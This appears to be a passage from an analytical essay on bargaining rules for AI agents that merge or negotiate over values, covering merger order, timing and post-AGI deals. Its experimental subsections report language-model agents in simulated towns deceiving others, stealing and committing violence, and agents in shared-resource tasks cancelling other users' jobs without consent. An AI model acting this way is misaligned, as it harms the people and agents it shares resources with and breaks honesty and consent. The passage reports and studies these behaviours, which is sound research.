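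The cheap-goods agent then arrives. It needs electricity but no land, and it brings no resources. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it gets the spare electricity. Each of the three parties gets 1/2 out of a possible 1, and the original two are no worse off.

Nash's rule gives a different answer. If research gets r, it uses r of the land and r of the electricity, which leaves 1 − r of the land for habitat and 1 − r of the electricity for cheap goods. The product of the three gains, r(1 − r)², peaks at r = 1/3, so research drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and habitat rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The habitat agent gains from the arrival of the cheap-goods agent, which brought nothing and has no interest in land, because whatever research gives up now benefits two parties instead of one. The cheap-goods agent has the same effect on research as a second copy of the habitat agent would, but a ban on copies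 with identical goals would not exclude it.

The relevant condition, which the economist William Thomson named *population monotonicity*, is that none of the original parties should gain when newcomers arrive and add nothing to what is available. Thomson proved in 1983 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that meets this condition together with four others. The outcome must not depend on the parties' names or on the scale of anyone's utility function. Small changes in the options must lead to small changes in the outcome. The rule must never choose an outcome that every party could improve on. This last condition is weaker than Pareto efficiency, and with three or more parties the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sometimes misses an improvement that would help only some of them without hurting the others.

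Suppose the cheap-goods agent takes the electricity it was promised and leaves, and the other two reopen their talks. Under Nash's rule, 1/3 of the electricity remains. Research can get at most 1/3, and the new talks again give it 1/3 and habitat 2/3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 1/2 of the electricity remains. Habitat could now get at most 1 and research at most 1/2, so giving each the same fraction of its maximum leaves habitat with 2/3 and research with 1/3. Research loses a third of what it had because the cheap-goods agent left after receiving its full share.

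| | Habitat | Research | Cheap goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: two parties | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Nash: newcomer arrives | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Nash: newcomer leaves, talks reopen | 2/3 | 1/3 | keeps 2/3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: two parties | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: newcomer arrives | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky: newcomer leaves, talks reopen | 2/3 | 1/3 | keeps 1/2 |

A rule is *consistent* if, whenever some parties leave with what they were promised, applying the rule again to the remaining parties confirms the original deal. Terje Lensberg proved in 1988 that the Nash solution is the only consistent rule that is Pareto efficient, ignores the parties' names and doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility function. Since Nash's rule lets the habitat agent gain from the newcomer, no rule with those three properties can both be consistent and satisfy Thomson's condition.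 A group of AI systems that expected its membership to change would have to decide whether arrivals or departures concerned it more.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, also removes some of the advantage of copying. If the habitat agent's copies all want more habitat in total, they have the same possible gain and get the same actual gain, so habitat still gets half the land. If each copy wants its own plot, copying gives as much advantage as it does under Nash's rule.

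### Five simulated towns

Researchers have also changed the membership of groups of language-model agents and watched what the groups did. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, built five simulated towns with ten agents each. The roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every town. Agents needed energy to stay alive. They could work, talk, steal, punch and set fire to buildings, and they could pass laws if 70% of voters approved. One model ran all ten agents in each of four towns, and the fifth had a mixture. After 15 days the towns looked like this:

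| Model | Agents alive | Crime | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real opposition |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rapid violence and arson | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | None |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with approval near 55% |

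The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Its voting record is the closest thing in the study to a negotiation between different values. Its agents voted more than those in any other town and agreed much less than the Claude agents did.

Some models also behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. For the Gemini agents, the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception in the all-Claude town, most by agents who begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. In the mixed town they confirmed 12, of which Gemini agents committed 10 and Claude agents none. They conclude that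 how well an agent behaves depends partly on the agents around it.

All the figures above come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each set-up "several times", without giving a number, and that the general character of each town stayed the same while the figures varied. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which rebuilt a smaller version of the world, describes the original study as having only one run per model. In the rebuilt version, three runs with the same rules and only Grok agents produced between 0 and 33 crimes, and between two and seven of the ten agents survived. These runs used a later Grok model and lasted three simulated days, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. But if identical towns can differ this much, a single run can't show whether a change in a crime rate came from the mix of agents or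 from chance.

The drop in Grok's crime rate in the mixed town of *Emergence World* could also partly reflect which characters Grok was playing. Each agent had a profile as well as a model, and the three Grok agents in that town had only three of the ten profiles. A Gemini agent had the profile called Anchor, whose instructions encouraged conflict and which accounted for 827 of 917 crimes in one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments. Profiles probably don't explain the whole drop, since Akkil and colleagues also report a high crime rate for another profile, Kade, when Grok ran it. To separate the effect of the profiles from that of the mixture, an experimenter would have to rotate the profiles among the models and run several mixtures several times each.

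A Claude town lost nobody while a Grok town died out, and this contrast is harder to attribute to luck if it recurred, as Akkil and colleagues say. So there is fair evidence that the choice of models can determine whether a group survives, but only weak evidence about what happens when different models are mixed.

### How common each value is

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and varied the values. Their simulated community starts with 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, who work in three factories. Each resident uses about one unit of resources a day, starts with roughly a week's supply, and dies if it runs out. Residents can give gifts, spend resources to create a new resident, or attack another resident and take everything it has. Residents receive a short prompt to either hold or reject one of ten basic human values from a standard list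 in psychology. The main measure is the average population over the run divided by the starting population.

When every resident received the same prompt, rejecting benevolence or security made the population collapse, and valuing power kept it low. Rejecting tradition led to a brief population boom, while conformity made almost no difference either way. Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of residents who received a prompt about benevolence, tradition or power from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps, with three runs at each level.

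Zhang and colleagues report tipping points, where a small change in the share has a large effect, but they are inconsistent about where these fall. The main text puts the sharp change at about 25% for residents who reject benevolence and about 75% for residents who value power. An appendix puts it near 50% for benevolence and tradition. For power, it describes a population measure close to zero at around 50% and breakpoints that are often closer to 75%. The appendix also gives a starting population of 15 for these runs instead of 25. Five levels with three runs at each are too few to locate a threshold precisely or to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Still, the population measure was nearly twice as high when all the residents valued benevolence as when 75% did. A second model, from the French company Mistral, showed similar patterns, though they warn that the exact thresholds depend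 on the model.

Another of their analyses is more relevant to path dependence. They started communities at sizes from 3 to 33, gave half the residents a value prompt, and estimated how fast each community grew or shrank at each size. The population tended to stay level at two sizes. A community above the lower one usually grew towards the upper one, and a community below it usually died out. Without any value prompts, the two sizes were 19 residents apart. When half the residents rejected benevolence, the gap shrank to 5.4, so far fewer early deaths could push a healthy community into collapse. Rejecting power also narrowed the gap, to 11.2, which is surprising given how badly communities that valued power did. Rejecting tradition widened it slightly, to 21.4.

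None of these residents negotiated over values, and each kept the same value prompt for the whole run. The setting was also deliberately harsh, which made benevolence more useful than it might be where resources are plentiful. But the results do suggest that a community can have a tipping point, which the bargaining formulas leave out. Under Nash's rule, each extra copy of the habitat agent adds less to habitat's share than the one before. The second copy raises the share from 1/2 to 2/3, and the tenth only from 9/10 to 10/11. In a community with a tipping point, one extra member could make little difference at most group sizes but a very large difference near the threshold. This happens in groups of language models where the size of a starting majority affects which convention wins.

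## The order in which agents merge or settle issues

When agents merge a few at a time, those who merge early can end up worse off, because Nash's rule counts a bloc as a single party. The order of mergers can therefore affect the final mixture of values.

Suppose the research, habitat and cheap-goods agents are dividing a fund. Each agent's utility is its share of the money, and none gets anything unless all three agree. If they bargain together, the Nash bargaining solution gives each a third. Now suppose research and habitat merge first. Their positions are identical, so they agree to split whatever the merged agent gets equally between their two goals. The merged agent then bargains with the cheap-goods agent as a single party. If the merged agent's share is y, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, y(1 − y), which gives y = 1/2. Cheap goods gets half the fund, and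 research and habitat get a quarter each.

| | Research | Habitat | Cheap goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bargain together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Research and habitat merge first | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Research and cheap goods merge first | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Habitat and cheap goods merge first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The goals, the fund and the bargaining rule are the same in every row. If the final merged agent kept these shares as permanent weights, it would give one goal twice the weight of each of the others just because that goal's agent joined last.

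An agent's share halves with each merger it goes through. If five agents merge in a chain, two at first and then the others one at a time, their shares are 1/16, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The last agent gets eight times as much as either of the first two. The pattern of mergers can matter too. Four agents in a chain get 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, but if they form two pairs and the pairs then merge, each agent goes through two mergers and gets a quarter.

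### The joint-bargaining paradox

In 1977 John Harsanyi pointed out that people can do worse by joining forces than by bargaining alone. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, because unions and cartels usually form to gain strength. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, cites the economists Chae and Heidhues, who explain that a group that merges swaps several "rights to talk" for one, which strengthens the outsiders.

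The paradox disappears if a merged agent has the sum of its members' weights. Under the asymmetric Nash solution, the research–habitat agent then has a weight of 2 against 1 for cheap goods. The product becomes y²(1 − y), which peaks at y = 2/3, so every goal gets a third. In general, a group with total weight W gets W/T of the fund, where T is everybody's combined weight, and a member with weight w gets w/W of the group's share. The W cancels, so the member gets w/T of the fund whatever the order of mergers.

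This works when the agents are dividing a single good. With several goods, the merged agent would also have to keep maximising the product of its members' gains. A merged agent that follows Harsanyi's theorem maximises a fixed weighted sum instead, so its deal with the outsider can still differ from the three-way deal.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions that includes both ways of counting. A group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, where α ≥ 0. A merged pair counts as one party when α = 0 and as two when α = 1. At α = 1/2 the pair's bargaining power is about 1.41, and research and habitat get about 0.29 each. At α = 2 it is 4, so they get 0.4 each and the agent left outside gets less than it would without the merger. In this example, the order of merging is irrelevant only when α = 1.

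Once the other two have merged, the cheap-goods agent has no reason to accept α = 1, because its share would fall from a half to a third. It can argue that it faces one agent with one power to refuse. The research and habitat agents can reply that their merger took nothing from anybody, so an outsider shouldn't profit from it. They would do better to get its agreement to α = 1 before they merge. If each agent is then equally likely to be the last to join, each gets a third on average under either rule. Any agent that dislikes risk should therefore prefer α = 1, which guarantees a third.

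Vidal-Puga shows how a bargaining procedure could have the same effect. Each bloc first agrees on a proposal, and a random draw then picks one bloc's proposal for the others to accept or reject. After a rejection, either the talks restart or the proposing bloc drops out. A bloc's chance of being picked is proportional to its size, whereas an earlier version gave every bloc the same chance, so nobody loses a right to talk by joining a bloc. In the example of the three agents, Vidal-Puga's formula gives each agent a third of the fund, whether or not two of them have merged.

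But counting members brings back the copying problem. Suppose only research and habitat have to agree, and habitat forms a bloc with a third agent that contributes nothing. Under the same formula, research's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, habitat's rises to 7/12, and the new partner gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends the view that a player who contributes nothing can still add to its bloc's bargaining power, but agents that can copy themselves could easily produce such partners. Adding weights therefore works only if the agents fix the total weight behind each goal before merging starts.

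### Averaging over all orders

Another way to deal with order is to average over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule of this kind in 1953. Imagine the agents entering a room one at a time, each getting credit for whatever its arrival adds to the total that the agents present can secure for themselves. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

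Here S is the set of agents that arrive before agent i, and v(S) is the total they can secure without the rest. In the fund example, the first two arrivals can secure nothing, and the third brings the total to 1. Each agent arrives last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

The agents could pay out these values directly. Merging in a random order would also give each agent a third of the fund on average, but one of them would still end up with half. Either way, the agents need a total that they can add up and divide among themselves, such as money, and utilities from unrelated goals don't provide one.

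Averaging over orders also doesn't remove the effect of a merger that has already happened. The Owen value, a 1977 extension of Shapley's rule, counts only the orders in which the members of a bloc arrive one after another. With research and habitat in a bloc, four orders remain, and cheap goods comes last in two of them. Cheap goods therefore gets 1/2, and research and habitat get 1/4 each, as they did when they merged first under Nash's rule.

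### When merging early pays

Dividing the fund is pure bargaining, in which nobody gains anything unless everybody agrees. Chae and Heidhues find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining but can be profitable in other cases. In one example from their *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, cable television companies negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets. Two companies on the same side of these markets can gain bargaining power by combining.

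Merging can also benefit a pair that gains by cooperating without the outsider. Vidal-Puga discusses an example from the economists Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis. Players 1 and 2 can each make 1 alone, player 3 can make about 2.69 alone, and all three together can make about 5.19. If players 1 and 2 can make 2.5 as a pair, joining as a bloc raises each one's value from 1.219 (the Shapley value) to 1.25 (the Owen value). If private information stops them from cooperating well, the pair makes only 2, no more than they would make separately, and joining lowers each one's value from 1.135 to 1.125. The members of a bloc always arrive together, so the Owen value gives more weight to what they can achieve as a pair.

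These calculations depend on which rule applies when nobody has merged, and bargaining theory doesn't determine that rule. Nash's solution uses a disagreement point for each individual and ignores what pairs could do on their own. Ray and Vohra (2025) note that economists still lack a widely applicable account of how a group divides its gains when subgroups have outside options.

A simpler reason to merge is to waste less of the fund on negotiation. Suppose three-way talks waste a fraction c of the fund, while talks between a merged pair and one outsider waste nothing. Research then gets (1 − c)/3 of the fund if it stays separate and 1/4 if it merges early with habitat, so it gains from merging if c is more than 1/4.

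### What separate agents lose

Experiments with language models give some idea of how large such losses can be. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. The users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise.

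In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all their AI jobs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, acting as a coordinator, achieved 64% of the best achievable value. A team of separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. In another setting, four agents had to get software fixes through a shared testing queue before a deadline. The gap was smaller there, as the Opus 5 team achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%.

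The team lost more than half the coordinator's value in the budget setting, but only about an eighth in the queue. If the same losses applied to the fund, Research would merge early with the budget loss, which is above the 1/4 threshold, and stay separate with the queue loss, which is below it. This comparison is rough because Paliskara and colleagues did not test partial mergers. A merged pair and an outsider would still be two separate agents, and might waste some of the fund themselves.

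Some of the teams' failures involved order. In the queue, teams merged the more valuable fix first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. In a third setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a shared trip, and one user made a specific request. The agent that finalized the order had almost always been sent the request by then, but the message was in the text the model was working from in only 47% to 67% of cases. Agents that had the request in view honored it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for the others. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded if agents could not check out before reading all messages, compared with 46% if nothing was changed.

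As the budget-sharing teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high group score is not evidence that everybody's interests were respected.

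Agents can also stay separate and still do well if they have good procedures and a common ranking of what matters. In the budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. In the queue, teams reached 97% of the best achievable value when a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priority order and the lead dropped the last fix at the start. In a fourth setting, a medical clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose the values used for scoring. Agents with different goals would have to negotiate the ranking, and the order of those negotiations could affect it.

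### Settling issues in stages

Order can also affect the outcome for agents that never merge, if they settle issues one at a time and treat each deal as binding. Let x and y be the utilities of the research and habitat agents, both starting from zero. If the agents negotiate all their issues at once, they can reach any outcome with x + y ≤ 1, and Nash's rule gives (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose they begin instead with a few issues that allow only x + 3y ≤ 0.6, so research loses three units of utility for each unit habitat gains. The product xy is then largest at (0.3, 0.1), and this deal becomes the disagreement point when they move on to the rest. The two agents have 0.4 between them, and they split the remaining 0.6 equally to reach (0.6, 0.4). If they had begun with issues that allowed 3x + y ≤ 0.6, they would have finished at (0.4, 0.6).

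The agents could avoid this by making the first deal provisional, so that it lapses if the later talks fail. The disagreement point would then stay at zero, and they would end at (0.5, 0.5). But if the later talks broke down, they would lose the first deal too.

Another option is to choose a bargaining rule whose final outcome doesn't depend on the stages. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, proposed a condition called step-by-step negotiations. If every outcome in a set S is also in a larger set T, then using the solution for S as the disagreement point for T must lead to the same final outcome as negotiating over T directly. Together with some milder conditions, this leaves only the *proportional solutions*, which increase the parties' gains in a fixed ratio until no further increase is possible. If the ratio is one to one, the rule is the *egalitarian solution*.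 In the example, it gives (0.15, 0.15) in the first stage and (0.5, 0.5) in the second, which is also the result of a single negotiation.

To see why other rules fail, suppose two parties divide a sum of money in equal instalments. Each instalment is the same problem, so they divide every one in the same ratio, and by Kalai's condition they divide the whole sum in that ratio too. In any other bargaining problem, we can choose a point just inside the frontier where the gains are in this ratio. If the parties first negotiate over a smaller set in which neither can do better than at this point, they will choose it. It then becomes their disagreement point, so neither will accept less in the full negotiation. We can put the point as close to the frontier as we like, so the final gains must be in the same ratio.

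### The cost of comparing utilities

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that proportional solutions require comparing the parties' gains, which is meaningless when utilities represent only preferences over gambles. If the habitat agent multiplied all its utility numbers by ten, the egalitarian solution, which equalizes gains, would leave it with 1/11 of the total and research with 10/11. An agent under this solution would therefore want to report its utilities in small numbers.

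*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a split in bargaining theory between treating utilities as numbers with no meaning of their own and giving them a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. AI systems could take the second approach and measure gains by how much money or computing time each would give up for them. This would supply a common unit, but a rich agent can offer more than a poor one for something they want equally, so the agents' resources would affect the comparison.

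The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could get, doesn't help either, because that maximum changes from stage to stage. In the first stage the maximum is 0.6 for research and 0.2 for habitat, so equal fractions give (0.3, 0.1), and the second stage again ends at (0.6, 0.4).

The egalitarian solution can also leave possible gains unused. If habitat can gain at most 0.2, research is also limited to 0.2, even if it could gain more without reducing habitat's gain. A modified version allows research the extra gain, but Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, notes that this version violates Kalai's condition.

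### Many small steps

In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) take the sequence of issues as given and study what happens when the steps become very small. Their agenda is a set of possible outcomes that grows continuously, for example when two partners divide profits as they come in. Each agreement is final and becomes the disagreement point for the next.

They prove that five conditions leave only one solution. At every moment, the parties divide the new gains equally, using the current rate at which one party's utility can be exchanged for the other's. With n parties, and f(x) as the time at which outcome x first becomes available, party i's utility grows at the rate

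1 / (n × ∂f/∂xᵢ)

For example, if the set grows as x + 3y ≤ t, research gains 1/2 and habitat gains 1/6 per unit of time, so they reach (0.3, 0.1) when t is 0.6.

Under this solution, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule lead to the same path as the steps shrink. The path also stays the same if a party changes its utility numbers in any way that preserves the order of its preferences. The result still depends on the agenda. O'Neill and colleagues require only that parties who stop and restart partway through a given agenda stay on the same path, whereas Kalai's condition requires the same outcome whichever smaller set comes first. The agents would therefore have to agree on the agenda. In the earlier example, research would want to start with x + 3y ≤ 0.6 and habitat with 3x + y ≤ 0.6.

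The number of rounds can also matter. Hu and Rocheteau (2020), in *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, model a seller and a buyer with limited money who exchange offers over bundles of goods. Negotiating everything in one round leads to Nash's solution, while dividing the negotiation into infinitely many rounds over tiny bundles leads to Kalai's.

Agents may also want a partial deal because they don't yet know what their options will be. Suppose research and habitat know that they can reach any outcome with x + 3y ≤ 0.6 and may later be able to reach any with x + y ≤ 1. An interim contract would protect them if the talks broke down while they waited, but neither will want to sign one that might weaken its position later. Rachmilevitch proves that, given three mild conditions, only the proportional solutions always allow an interim contract that improves both parties' disagreement points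 without changing the final outcome in either case. Under the egalitarian solution, research and habitat could sign an interim contract for (0.1, 0.1) and still finish at (0.15, 0.15) or (0.5, 0.5). Under Nash's rule, no such contract exists, because the interim gains would have to be three to one to leave the smaller problem's outcome unchanged and one to one for the larger.

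## Agreements made before or after the facts are known

Agents may merge before they know which of their goals will take few resources to pursue. If they do, the merged agent may favor different goals than it would have if they had waited.

Suppose the research and habitat agents share one unit of electricity. Each can turn a unit of electricity into one unit of what it wants, and its utility is the amount it gets. A breakthrough will soon let one agent make three times as much per unit of electricity, and each is equally likely to benefit. Neither gets anything without a deal.

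If they merge now, they might design the merged agent to maximise the sum of their utilities. After the breakthrough, the unit of electricity is worth 3 to the lucky side and 1 to the other, so the merged agent gives the lucky side all of it. If they wait and then use the Nash bargaining solution, the lucky side gets the share s that maximises 3s × (1 − s), which is 1/2. The egalitarian solution, which equalises gains, would give the lucky side a quarter.

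| | Research is lucky | Habitat is lucky | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge first, maximise the sum | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 1.5 |
| Learn first, then use Nash's solution | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 |
| Learn first, then equalise gains | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 |

Both agents expect to do better if they merge before learning the facts, but one of them will end up with nothing, and which one is a matter of chance. This is order dependence, because the agents merge and learn in both cases and only the order differs. The merged agent always weights the two goals equally but acts on only one of them.

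The result is this extreme because each agent values its last unit as much as its first. If utility were the square root of the amount produced, the merged agent would give the lucky side three-quarters of the electricity. Each agent's expected utility would be 1, compared with about 0.97 if they used Nash's solution after learning which side was lucky, so they would gain very little by merging early.

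### Myerson's timing effect

*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) proves two theorems about which rules avoid conflicts over timing. The first shows that if each party must expect the same utility whether the group applies the rule before or after the facts are known, the only Pareto efficient rules are utilitarian ones, which maximise a sum of utilities with fixed weights. In the example, the plain sum gives everything to the lucky side no matter when the agents adopt it.

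The second theorem requires only that no party expect to do worse by agreeing early than by waiting. If the rule must also be efficient and satisfy Nash's independence condition, it has to be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The egalitarian solution gives each agent 0.75 if the agents wait. If they agree in advance by applying it to their expected utilities, they choose the plan that gives everything to the lucky side, and each expects 1.5.

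Nash's solution is efficient and satisfies the independence condition, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so in some cases it must give one party a reason to wait. Suppose the agents have an even chance of getting either one unit of land to divide or a joint project worth 0.2 to research and 1 to habitat. If they wait, they will split any land equally, so research expects 0.35 and habitat expects 0.75. If they bargain now, Nash's solution gives research nine-tenths of any land to make up for the project, and each expects 0.55. Research therefore wants to sign now and habitat wants to wait, so they must first agree on when to negotiate.

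In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, Perles and Maschler found a rule for two parties under which both always prefer to agree immediately. The rule does not satisfy the independence condition. Perles also showed that no rule of this kind exists for three parties, which limits its use for larger groups of AI systems.

Another candidate is the relative utilitarian solution, which measures each party's gain as a fraction of the most it could gain and maximises the sum of these fractions. It needs no common scale for utilities. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) finds that, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, it is efficient when judged before a lottery determines which bargaining problem the parties will face. *Rational Bargaining* derives the same rule partly by requiring that parties neither gain nor lose by randomising over actions.

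The agents would still have to decide when to measure the maximum gains. In the electricity example, the lucky side's maximum triples along with its output, so if the agents measure after the breakthrough, every division of the electricity gets the same score. The rule gives everything to the lucky side only if the agents measured the maximum gains before the breakthrough.

### Agents with different predictions

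In these examples, both agents agree on the odds. If they disagree, they have another reason to sign early, because each will want to bet on its own predictions.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

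A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, then whatever the color, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and halving it scores 20. The robot could use the color to break a tie, but at least one owner would still expect no more than 20.

Critch proved the general result for machines that make a series of decisions. To be Pareto efficient, the machine must keep changing the weight it puts on each party's expected utility, according to the rule

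current weight of party i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations so far)

Here wᵢ is the party's starting weight, and Pᵢ is the probability its original beliefs assigned to everything the machine has since observed, given the machine's own actions. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If the cake is red and Alice and Bob started with equal weights, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and halving it scores 20. When the parties share the same beliefs, their weights never change, which gives the fixed weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

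Suppose the research and habitat agents start with equal weights but disagree about the climate. The research agent expects each year to be dry with probability 0.8 and wet with probability 0.2, while the habitat agent expects the reverse. Both treat the years as independent.

| Observations | Research's probability | Habitat's probability | Weights, research to habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
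| Dry, dry | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| Dry, wet | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 to 1 |
| Wet, dry | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 to 1 |

A wet year cancels a dry one whichever comes first. Only the totals matter, so in Page's terms the weights are phat-dependent.

Order would matter if the predictions changed from year to year. Suppose research expected a dry year followed by a wet one, habitat expected a wet year followed by a dry one, and each gave its prediction for each year a probability of 0.8. The weights would then favor research by 16 to 1 if the dry year came first, and habitat by the same ratio if the wet year did. Even when the changes to the weights cancel out, the effects of the merged agent's actions may not. After a dry first year, it favors research by 4 to 1 during the second, and any wetland it builds on that year may be lost permanently.

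The weights can also become very unequal. If habitat's predictions are right, a typical decade has eight wet years and two dry ones, which makes the weights 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, in its favor. If wet and dry years are equally common, the weights never settle, and each side will at some point have nearly all the influence, because four more years of one kind than the other are enough to make the weights 256 to 1.

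Both agents would sign this deal willingly. Each estimates that it has a 0.8 chance of holding a weight of 0.8 after the first year and a 0.2 chance of holding 0.2, for an average of 0.68. The two averages add up to more than 1, so at least one agent must be overestimating its prospects. This is a reason to give their unanimity less moral weight than an agreement based on shared beliefs. Also, forecasting rainfall correctly doesn't show that an agent's goals are better. Critch grants that the result is counterintuitive but replies that under any policy without this result, the parties would still want to make a bet with each other.

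Mathematically, the machine behaves as if it started out unsure which party's utility function was correct and treated the weather as evidence. Critch suggests that a person who worked roughly this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thinks Bob knows something about the cake that she doesn't, she should change her prediction instead of betting. AI systems that could share all their data might therefore have few such bets left to make. Critch also notes that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, and that efficiency doesn't depend on what each party could get without a deal.

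Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling such bets. They add that the result extends to any number of parties combined one after another in any order. But the result concerns only which policies are efficient, so bargaining at each merger can still give different weights depending on who merged first, as in the previous section.

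### When the losing party wants to renegotiate

Once the facts are known, the losing party will want to renegotiate. The unlucky agent in the electricity example gets nothing from the early deal but would get 0.5 from new talks. Renegotiating would waste nothing, since (3, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) are both Pareto efficient by then. But if either agent can always force new talks, the early deal is no better than waiting, because both know that they will split the electricity equally in the end.

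A partly binding deal keeps some of the benefit. Suppose an agent that breaks the deal can get 0.2. The early deal must then leave the unlucky side at least 0.2, so the lucky side can get up to 2.4. Each agent expects 1.3, compared with 1.5 under a fully binding deal and 1 without one.

In *Bargaining over risky assets*, Yıldız studies agents who lose nothing directly by waiting, because they don't discount the future and any division possible at the start remains possible until the end. But as news arrives, some contracts become worse for one agent than no contract, so the agents agree immediately. Agreeing early helps them only if the contract still binds them after the news arrives.

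A full merger is one way to make the agreement hold. If the original agents have handed over their resources and shut down, none of them is left to renegotiate. A merged agent that follows Critch's rule also has no reason to reopen the deal, because the changes in its weights are part of a single plan that was best by its original objective.

Other agents might not need a binding contract. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes* suggested that some could work out, after the facts are known, what they would have agreed to beforehand and honor it. The commenter compared this to an insurer that pays everyone whose house burned down and collects a little from everyone else, although nobody bought a policy in advance. The commenter conceded that some agents may not be capable of this by the first time it matters.

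### Early deals about the world after advanced AI

Governments and AI developers face a similar choice, because they don't yet know who will lead once AI far surpasses human abilities. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals about that period can only be made early.

In its main example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each side 5,000 is far better for both.

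As one side pulls ahead, the sides have less to gain from a deal. Forethought measures this gain as the surplus left from the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to match its gamble.

| Chance that the US wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Forethought proves that the expected surplus falls over time, whatever the starting odds. If both sides update rationally on the same news, they can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction. The surplus is a concave function of the odds, so a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away subtracts.

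Under Nash's solution, each country gets 5,000 units at even odds. If they waited and news made one side 90% likely to win, that side would get about 8,850 units and the other about 1,150. Before the news, an even chance of either share is worth only about 3,190 guaranteed units to each country. Waiting would therefore be equivalent to each country giving up over a third of its 5,000 units.

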